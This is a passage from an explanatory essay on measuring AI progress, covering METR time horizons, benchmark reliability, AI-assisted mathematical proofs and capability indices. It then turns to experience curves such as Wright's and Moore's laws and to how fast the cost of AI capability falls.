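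The figures in the table come from Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded METR's set of tasks from 170 to 228. METR calculated how fast the horizon of the best models had been doubling, using models released up to late 2025.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

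The choice of tasks affects these rates. The older set gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. The new set lowered METR's estimate for one early version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models had not changed.

METR warns that estimates above about 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent usually fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Once a model can do most of the long tasks, one or two extra successes can move its horizon by many hours, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 61 hours.

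Progress has still been faster than informed people expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought this was much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In November, METR published results from a new set of much longer, more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. Most of the human completion times in the new set are again estimates.

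Errors in the human task times affect the horizons much more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reran the earlier analysis, handling those times in several different ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A reported horizon of 10 hours could then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

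A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the rapid growth up to 2024 came from crossing the easier range. But the best horizon was already about an hour in early 2025, and it has since doubled roughly five times in the harder range. Programs of the 1960s stalled after a few more steps, but nothing like that has happened yet on these software tasks.

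### Problems set by outsiders

AI developers usually report scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Outsiders write most of them, which is an improvement on Dostert choosing his own sentences. But if a test problem or its answer is on the internet, a model may have memorised it in training. If a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's problems without memorisation, and has memorised the answers to a random quarter of all the problems, it will score 70%. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, is exposed to this because it uses problems from open-source projects, whose developers published their own solutions.

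METR keeps some of its tasks private, but *How to game the METR plot* points out that descriptions of many tasks are public and that few tasks fall in the range that determines a leading model's horizon. A developer could therefore raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

Unsolved problems in mathematics avoid this difficulty, since nobody has an answer to leak. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough values of *s* is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …. The hypothesis states that, apart from a known and uninteresting set, every point where the function equals zero has a real part of ½. If true, it tightly limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. For example, about 38 billion numbers below a trillion are prime, and a standard formula for that count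 could be off by at most about 1.1 million.

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The proof runs to 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Within a day, mathematicians had confirmed it with several independent checking programs. These programs can't check whether the statement in the code matches Riemann's, so experts have to compare the two, as *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the result the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof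 of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI had solved another in September, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Williams. A language model had first settled a fairly famous mathematical problem only six months earlier.

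Skilled people had worked on these problems for decades, and nobody simplified them to suit a computer. Forecasters did not expect the Riemann proof. Williams reports that a group with strong forecasting records had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

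These results are weaker evidence about how often AI succeeds. OpenAI published 706 significant mathematical results at once in October, but readers can't calculate a success rate unless the company also publishes the failures. Alpöge also supplied judgement that Claude might have lacked. By his account, he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, has a rival 900-page draft that others are still checking. If it is correct, an exceptional person could have resolved the hypothesis without AI in 2026.

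### One model for many tasks

Unlike the developers of DENDRAL, who built it for a single field, today's developers train one model on a huge range of material, and users can ask it to write code, summarise a contract or prove a theorem. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a way to measure this general ability. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale by fitting a logistic curve for each:

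expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how steeply scores rise. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. Suppose two models score 40% and 90% on an easy benchmark, and only the stronger one takes a harder benchmark, scoring 30%. Because the stronger model took both, Epoch can work out how much harder the second benchmark is and predict what the weaker model would score on it. Epoch can therefore compare models released years apart that never took the same test.

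OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 on the index in September 2024, and o3 scored 147 seven months later. Both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for other models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now lead the index.

The ECI scale has no natural unit. The best ECI score has risen in a straight line while the best time horizon has grown exponentially, but both can describe the same progress if each doubling of the horizon corresponds to three to five ECI points. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the same is true of every measure of AI ability, so no chart can settle whether AI is "improving exponentially". The ECI is good evidence that newer models beat older ones across many tests, but not that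 a 14-point gain always means the same increase in useful ability.

A model's ability also varies greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) found that time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

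Some expert work has shifted from writing rules to building training tasks. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can grade each attempt. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three of the four measures it examined, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have deliberately pushed for improvement. If every new field needs its own large collection of automatically graded tasks, today's models are less general than they look. However, one collection can improve performance on thousands of problems, which the rules in XCON could not do.

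The best test is a task that nobody trained the model to do. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that models struggled to improve at an unfamiliar, complex board game by playing it. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs puzzles to be unlike anything in a model's training, later described GPT-6 Astra as a step change in how efficiently a model learns to solve new environments. Kamradt knew the result well, but his comment appears in OpenAI's own announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and OpenAI chose what to print.

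### Ordinary work

A program can pass automatic tests and still be badly written. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four experienced developers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects they maintain, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. A model that scores 60% on the benchmark might therefore write acceptable code for only about 30% of the problems.

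The result is a fair criticism of the benchmark, but it understates what the models can do. METR used agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, and unlike human programmers, they had no chance to revise their work after a reviewer's comments. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular fix, so a different but equally good solution can fail.

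Tidy tasks also make AI look more capable than it is at real work. METR rated its original tasks for "messiness", or features that make real work harder, such as unclear goals. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. Those models were from early 2025, and the rest of the evidence on ordinary work is more recent.

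The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. People compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered and judge whether a client would accept it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects (6) at launch and 15.8% (38) eight months later, according to the center's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*.

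The sixfold rise shows that progress is not confined to programming. The level is still much lower than time horizons would suggest. On METR's fitted curve, Claude Opus 4.6 would complete about 39% of 25-hour software tasks, and several stronger models had appeared by the time of the 15.8% result. Much of the freelance work involves images, video or three-dimensional design, which models handle less well than text. Even a perfect score would not mean that AI could take over these jobs, because clients had already defined each project clearly, as Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

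The tasks that AI companies' own staff give to agents provide a test closer to daily work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how agents performed on tasks from its researchers. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded on 79% of jobs monitoring a training run but failed 75% of complex programming jobs on inference, the software that runs trained models. If success rates fell with task length as they did for Opus 4.6, a model with a 40-hour horizon would complete more than 80% of three-hour tasks, compared with the 46% that OpenAI's researchers saw in the two-to-four-hour range.

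Ramez Naam, an author and investor, estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) that the horizon for real work at an 80% success rate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR-style estimates for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures and inferred the METR-style horizons from ECI scores. Employees also choose which tasks to give an agent, and those tasks often require knowledge of the company, which METR deliberately avoids in its own tasks. But OpenAI agrees that its models do worse on its staff's tasks than on METR's original ones.

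In a similar comparison, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work and judged the results by the standard it expects of an employee. None of the models met that standard, not even the two at the top of the ECI (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Work that falls short of it can still be useful, since an employee may save hours by starting from a flawed draft.

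Models did worst where the work required judgement. In its November update, METR asked them to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use, and the staff found none of the designs good enough. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both tasks resemble parts of a researcher's job, but METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so its results are better evidence of models' present weakness than of how quickly they are improving.

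### Whether the ability will spread to work that is hard to check

Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because Lean can check a proof with little computation. A model can try thousands of approaches and succeed even if all but one fail. The same checks provide feedback for reinforcement learning. No program can grade a thousand choices of research direction overnight, because it may take a year to find out whether a choice was good, and even then it may be unclear whether another would have been better.

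One reading of the evidence is that ability learned on checkable problems will spread to other work after a delay. A long proof requires planning, noticing mistakes and abandoning approaches that lead nowhere, as do most hard jobs. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting points. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons for real work doubled every 3.6 months, as they do on METR's tasks, real work would be about 18 months behind.

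The opposing view is that the skill is specific to problems with clear answers. Williams writes that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Calculators were better than any person at arithmetic for decades without becoming better at anything else. If this view is right, AI improves more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, and the gap keeps growing. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR-style estimates. This is the best evidence against a fixed delay, but it covers only four months, and OpenAI's staff may have given their agents harder tasks as the agents improved.

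METR can give the same task, designing new AI tests, to each generation of models, so a changing mix of work doesn't distort the comparison. A year ago, METR rated every model's attempts "clearly below the bar". According to Faisal, it now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though METR's staff still would not use any of the designs. Models' judgement therefore seems to be improving on at least one task with no automatic grader, but one task is too little evidence to tell whether it is improving as fast as their programming and mathematics.

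## How experience curves work and which technologies follow them

Even a capable machine is of little use if it costs more than the alternative, as the US Air Force found with machine translation in the 1960s. Many technologies start out too expensive for most uses and get cheaper as companies make more of them. A technology follows an experience curve if its unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

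### Wright's law

Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, described this pattern in 1936. He looked at the cost of building one model of aeroplane in one factory, so he was measuring better manufacturing of a fixed design and not the effect of new designs, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out. Later researchers applied his formula to whole industries:

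C(X) = C₀ (X ÷ X₀)⁻ᵇ

Here X is the number of units ever made, C(X) is the cost of a unit at that point, and C₀ is the cost when the total was X₀. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ, which cuts it by a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. This fraction is called the learning rate.

Suppose a product has a learning rate of 20% (*b* is then about 0.32) and costs $1,000 once its makers have produced 1,000 units. It will cost $800 at 2,000 units and $640 at 4,000. After ten doublings, at about a million units, it will cost about $107 (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 of the original cost). The first doubling took 1,000 more units and the tenth took 512,000, so costs keep falling quickly only if production keeps growing.

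Engineers still use this formula for planning. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses it to estimate how much cheaper fusion plants might become as more are built. Nobody has built a commercial fusion plant, so any learning rate for one is an assumption.

### Why Moore's law looks the same

Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers have generalised Moore's law to mean that a technology's cost falls exponentially with time:

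C(t) = C₀e⁻ᵐᵗ

Under Moore's law, cost falls at the same rate however much companies produce. Under Wright's law, someone has to make and buy the expensive early units first. The difference matters a great deal to a government considering a subsidy, but past data rarely reveal which law is right. In 1979 Devendra Sahal explained why. If cumulative production also grows exponentially, at a rate *g*, then X = X₀eᵍᵗ, and *t* equals ln(X ÷ X₀) ÷ *g*. Putting that into Moore's law gives

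C = C₀ (X ÷ X₀)^(−*m*/*g*)

This is Wright's law with *b* equal to *m* ÷ *g*. For example, if cost falls 10% a year and cumulative production doubles every three years, each doubling cuts cost to 0.9³, or 73%, of its previous level. A 10% yearly decline and a 27% learning rate would both fit the data perfectly.

The forecasts differ when production growth changes. If yearly output of that product stayed level for ten years, its cost would fall to 35% of its starting level under Moore's law. Under Wright's law it would fall only to 60%, because cumulative production would triple.

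Solar power will probably provide such a test. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if they kept growing at their present rate, so growth has to slow before then. Their central forecast for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's law.

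### How well the curves predict

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested these laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer. For each technology, it fitted each formula to the data up to a past year and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, and Moore's was close behind. A formula based only on yearly output, which represents the savings from bigger factories, did worse over short periods. That suggests accumulated experience matters as well as scale.

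*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate. When one law was wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction by a similar amount, so agreement between the two is no reason for extra confidence.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

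yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and nₜ is a random shock of typical size *K*. A shock lasts. If a shortage of materials raises the cost this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher level. With a long record, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on *m* years of data, is about

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The formula's first term comes from future shocks, and the second from errors in estimating the trend. Good and bad years also tend to come in runs, which makes the forecast errors larger. Farmer and Lafond found that, once adjusted for this, the formula matched the errors of more than 6,000 test forecasts, though beyond about a decade progress tended to be a little slower than forecast.

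They used the method to forecast the price of solar panels, which was 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013. Their trend implied about 30 cents by 2023, and Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual cost that year at 26 cents, in 2020 dollars. Even with 33 years of data, the forecast gave a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

The table converts some of Farmer and Lafond's drift estimates into yearly changes.

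| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 10 months |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 17 months |
| Solar panels | 34 | 10% | 7 years |
| Danish wind turbines | 20 | 4% | 17 years |
| US milk | 79 | 2% | 35 years |
| US nuclear electricity | 20 | none (cost rose) | – |

Computing gets cheaper unusually fast, but many other products get cheaper in the same way. The products that improved fastest were also the least predictable, with larger shocks from year to year.

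These tests provide little evidence of how often new technologies get cheaper at all. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, so a product that investors abandoned after three years could not qualify. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved. The tests are good evidence only that an established trend tends to continue.

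### Nordhaus's criticism

The economist William Nordhaus argued that an experience curve mixes up learning with progress from outside the industry, such as better materials or cheaper computers, and with the effect of lower prices on demand. Cheaper products sell better, so if costs fell for reasons unrelated to production, production would still rise, and a chart of cost against production would look like learning.

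The size of the mistake is easy to work out. Suppose outside progress cuts costs at a rate *h* a year and learning cuts them by a further *b* × *g*, where *g* is again the growth of cumulative production. Someone who attributes the whole decline to production will measure

apparent *b* = (*h* + *bg*) ÷ *g* = *b* + *h*/*g*

If *h* is 4%, *g* is 20% and the true *b* is 0.15, the apparent *b* is 0.35. The chart then shows a learning rate of 22%, although each doubling of production cuts costs by only 10%. A government that relied on the chart and paid for an extra doubling would get less than half the cost reduction it expected.

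The Second World War allowed a better test, because the US military bought what it needed whether or not prices were falling. Production also rose steeply and then fell, so experience did not grow in step with time. Ford's output of one model of armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, collected similar records for ships, aircraft and vehicles, along with cost data for more than 500 military products. They attribute the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a general trend over time.

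Nordhaus was therefore right that a simple curve can greatly exaggerate learning, but learning was still substantial. Its share of the fall in costs varied widely between products, and "experience" here includes any research or new machinery that grew along with production. Which cause is larger hardly matters for judging whether a boom is real, since customers gain from lower costs either way. It matters more after a crash, because if half of a technology's progress doesn't depend on its own production, a collapse in investment would slow the fall in costs without stopping it.

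### Solar panels and nuclear reactors

A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, more than 2,000 times its price in 2013. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the costs of building a solar installation besides the panels, such as labour, permits and wiring, have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990, as fast as the cost of the panels themselves.

The experience curve for one component can be a poor guide to what customers will eventually pay, because other costs may not fall with it. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the cost of installing and connecting them has not fallen, probably because larger turbines are harder to put up. If turbines and installation each make up half the cost of a wind farm, even free turbines would only halve it. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind electricity to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour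 while solar keeps getting cheaper.

Nuclear construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and 2000s and at least doubled in France, according to *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025). In a later correction, Liu and colleagues noted that France's national auditors put recent construction there at over $10 per watt. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

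France's nuclear costs rose substantially despite standard designs, stable regulation and central planning, which Grubler (2010) called "negative learning" in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*. Slides from CERNA, a Paris research centre, cite his finding that reactors built after 1990 cost 3.5 times as much per megawatt as those of 1974. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* used official figures published in 2012 and concluded that earlier studies had overestimated the rise. It also found that costs fell when France repeated a reactor of the same size and type. That is close to what Wright originally measured, and it suggests that French builders were learning but kept moving to larger and more complex reactors.

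Other countries did better. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* covers 349 reactors in seven countries and reports that costs fell continuously in South Korea, where one utility designs, builds and runs all the reactors. In China, costs had halved by the early 2000s, helped by stable rules and domestic suppliers, some of whose parts cost half as much as imports. Chinese costs have been roughly level since, even though the country has built dozens more reactors. Nuclear costs do not have to rise, but even China's have not followed an experience curve like solar's.

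Part of the American cost increase paid for added safety. Regulators demanded more of it, especially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so a reactor finished in the 1980s was a different product from one from the 1960s. A comparison of cost per watt includes the cost of the added safety but not its benefit.

### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining depends on computer guesses whose cost has fallen steeply, although users do not want the guesses themselves. Miners compete to add the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger. Their machines make trillions of guesses a second at a number that solves a puzzle, and the first miner to find one receives new bitcoins. The first specialised mining machine, in 2013, used 1,200 joules of energy per trillion guesses. A model announced in May 2025 uses 9.7, a 124-fold improvement in 12 years, according to TheEnergyMag's *The Hidden Message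 of Bitmain’s S23 Rollout* (2025).

The extra guesses do not produce extra coins. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), the network's software adjusts the puzzle every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, so that a new block appears every ten minutes on average. If miners double their computing power, blocks arrive faster until the puzzle becomes twice as hard, and each machine then earns half as much. The network's computing power grew about 330-fold between 2016 and 2024. Since the software last cut the reward in 2024, miners have received 3.125 new bitcoins a block, or about 450 a day.

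Better chips do not make transactions cheaper either. A block has limited space, and miners usually choose the transactions that offer the highest fees for their size, so fees depend on how many people want space. Chips were not the reason fees were low in July 2025, when fees made up just under 1% of miners' rewards, according to TheMinerMag (2025).

Bitcoin's supporters can point out that computing power provides security, which users want. But that security depends on how much miners spend, so cheaper guesses do not improve it by themselves. Someone who controlled more than half of the computing power could reverse transactions, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that the machines for such an attack would cost at least $11 billion. If machines halved in price and miners bought twice as many, an attacker would need twice as many too, and the attack would cost the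 same.

### What to measure

A good sign of a real boom is a sustained fall in the cost of a unit of something users want, at constant quality. The unit is easy to choose for electricity, because a kilowatt-hour stays much the same over the decades, although power available only when the sun shines is worth less than power on demand. The choice is harder for most products because their quality changes. If a $400 television replaces an older $400 model with a much worse picture, buyers get more for their money even though the price is the same. If a $50 lamp replaces a $100 lamp that lasted twice as long, an hour of light costs the same as before.

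Economists can correct for this by estimating what buyers pay for each feature, such as screen size, and comparing prices for the same set of features. That takes far more data than a list of prices. Farmer and Lafond wanted to adjust their whole collection but found the work prohibitive, and dropping every doubtful product would have left them with little data. For AI, a task completed to a fixed standard is a better unit than a token.

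The figure should also measure cost, not just price. eToys could keep its prices low only while its investors' money lasted. A price that keeps falling while the seller earns a profit is much stronger evidence of falling costs.

How many years of data it takes to detect a falling cost depends on the technology. Solar panel costs fall by an average of 10% a year, but with their usual shocks they would still rise in about one year out of four, and it would take at least six years of data to be reasonably sure that the trend was downward at all. Memory chip costs fell by more than a third a year, so about two years of data would be enough.

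Even a long and genuine decline in cost does not show that investors will make money. Carrying data over fibre became much cheaper during the telecoms bubble, but many carriers still went bankrupt. When a price halves, customers have to buy twice as much to keep the seller's revenue the same. Early buyers of equipment can also be undercut. If its cost falls 12% a year, a competitor who enters five years later pays 47% less for the same capacity and can make a profit at prices too low for the first company to repay its loans.

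## What AI capability costs and how fast the cost falls

To compare prices at constant quality, researchers choose a test score, or a task done to a set standard, and find the cheapest model that can reach it at each date. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye (2026) put the fall at 725-fold in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

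The cost of a task is the number of tokens the model uses times the price per token, and the two can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score. The total cost fell only to about a third, because each token cost nearly three times as much.

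Token prices have usually fallen too, but much more slowly than the cost of getting a fixed result. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that token prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones.

### How fast the price falls

In 2025, Epoch AI examined six benchmarks and found that the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The data ran from April 2023 to March 2025, and the steepest falls came in the final year.

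Those figures were probably too high. They compared prices per token, but reasoning models generate far more tokens for each answer. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but generates five times as many, each answer costs half as much. Epoch AI now also thinks the estimate was unusually vulnerable to developers training their models on material similar to the tests.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided the first problem by calculating the cost of running each whole benchmark. They fitted the equation

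log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × *t* + error

where *t* is time and the logit, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), stretches out scores near 0% and 100%. β₂ then measures how quickly the price changes for models with the same score. They left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since few buyers would choose it.

Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The 90% confidence intervals are wide, from 2.4 to 11.5 for GPQA Diamond and from 5.3 to 25.9 for Mock AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, was a factor of 4.7 a year, but it is based on only 13 data points and doesn't rule out a price increase.

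The newest estimate, by Roodman and Bye, shows a faster fall. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, the price of reaching a fixed score fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. At the overall rate, the price halves in just over three months, compared with ten months for DNA sequencing, whose cost fell fastest in Farmer and Lafond's data.

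The price of a given score falls fastest when a model first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell faster for higher scores, at 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. A business that already has a model good enough for its work can therefore expect much smaller savings than the average rate would bring.

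### Chips, algorithms and margins

Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes of falling prices by comparing all models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. If prices fall faster for all models than for open-weight ones, shrinking profit margins probably explain the difference. They then removed the effect of chips getting about 30% cheaper each year for the same performance, and attributed the rest to algorithms. The table shows the results of applying their method to their published trends.

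| Source of the yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| More efficient algorithms and smaller models | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Thinner margins | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| **All three multiplied together** | **5.3-fold** | **11.7-fold** |

The estimates agree well for algorithms but not for margins. The margins row is the least reliable because it is one uncertain trend divided by another. It would also include any technical lead that companies with closed models had gained.

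Smaller models count as algorithmic progress here, and nobody has measured their share separately. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one's answers. Developers also commonly use a mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the model for each token. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest. Some models may also be too small to work as capable agents however well they are trained, so the savings from shrinking models could run out.

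Developers can also reduce running costs by spending more on training, but the price per answer does not show that extra spending. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference computing tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training computing. For a model that costs $10 million to train and $1 billion to run over its lifetime, the total would fall from $1.01 billion to $200 million if the cut took 10 times the training. If it took 100 times, the total would rise to $1.1 billion, even though each answer would cost a tenth as much to produce.

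### The efficiency of training

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly the computing needed to train a model of fixed ability falls. They took capability scores like those in the Epoch Capabilities Index and related them to training computation:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

*C* is a model's capability, and *F* is the number of operations used to train it. *k* determines how much capability increases with extra computing, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find *k*, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in one family share the same training recipe, so their capabilities differ mainly because of computing. The average *k* was 0.168.

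Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)). Overall capability rose by about 0.55 a year, so better algorithms would account for slightly more than half of the progress.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. It depends on *k*, and the three families gave rates of 4, 5 and 20, with a full range from 1 to 50. The method also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of computing in small and large models.

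That assumption may be wrong. In a second paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and co-authors estimate that some of the most important advances save much more computing at large scales. One was the switch to the transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models. Over the years, developers of the largest models have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small developers' gains have been closer to the improvement in hardware. If this is right, a limit on computing would also slow algorithmic progress. Similarly, under Wright's law, costs stop falling if production stops.

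Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, used company data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

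Kaplan also considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Even if most progress comes from better algorithms, researchers need computing to find and test them. A lab's computing budget can therefore grow much faster than the cost of training any one model.

### Why total bills still rise

Running the best available model gets more expensive each year, even though matching the previous year's best gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on their benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a record score takes 100 times as much of it, setting the record costs ten times more. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

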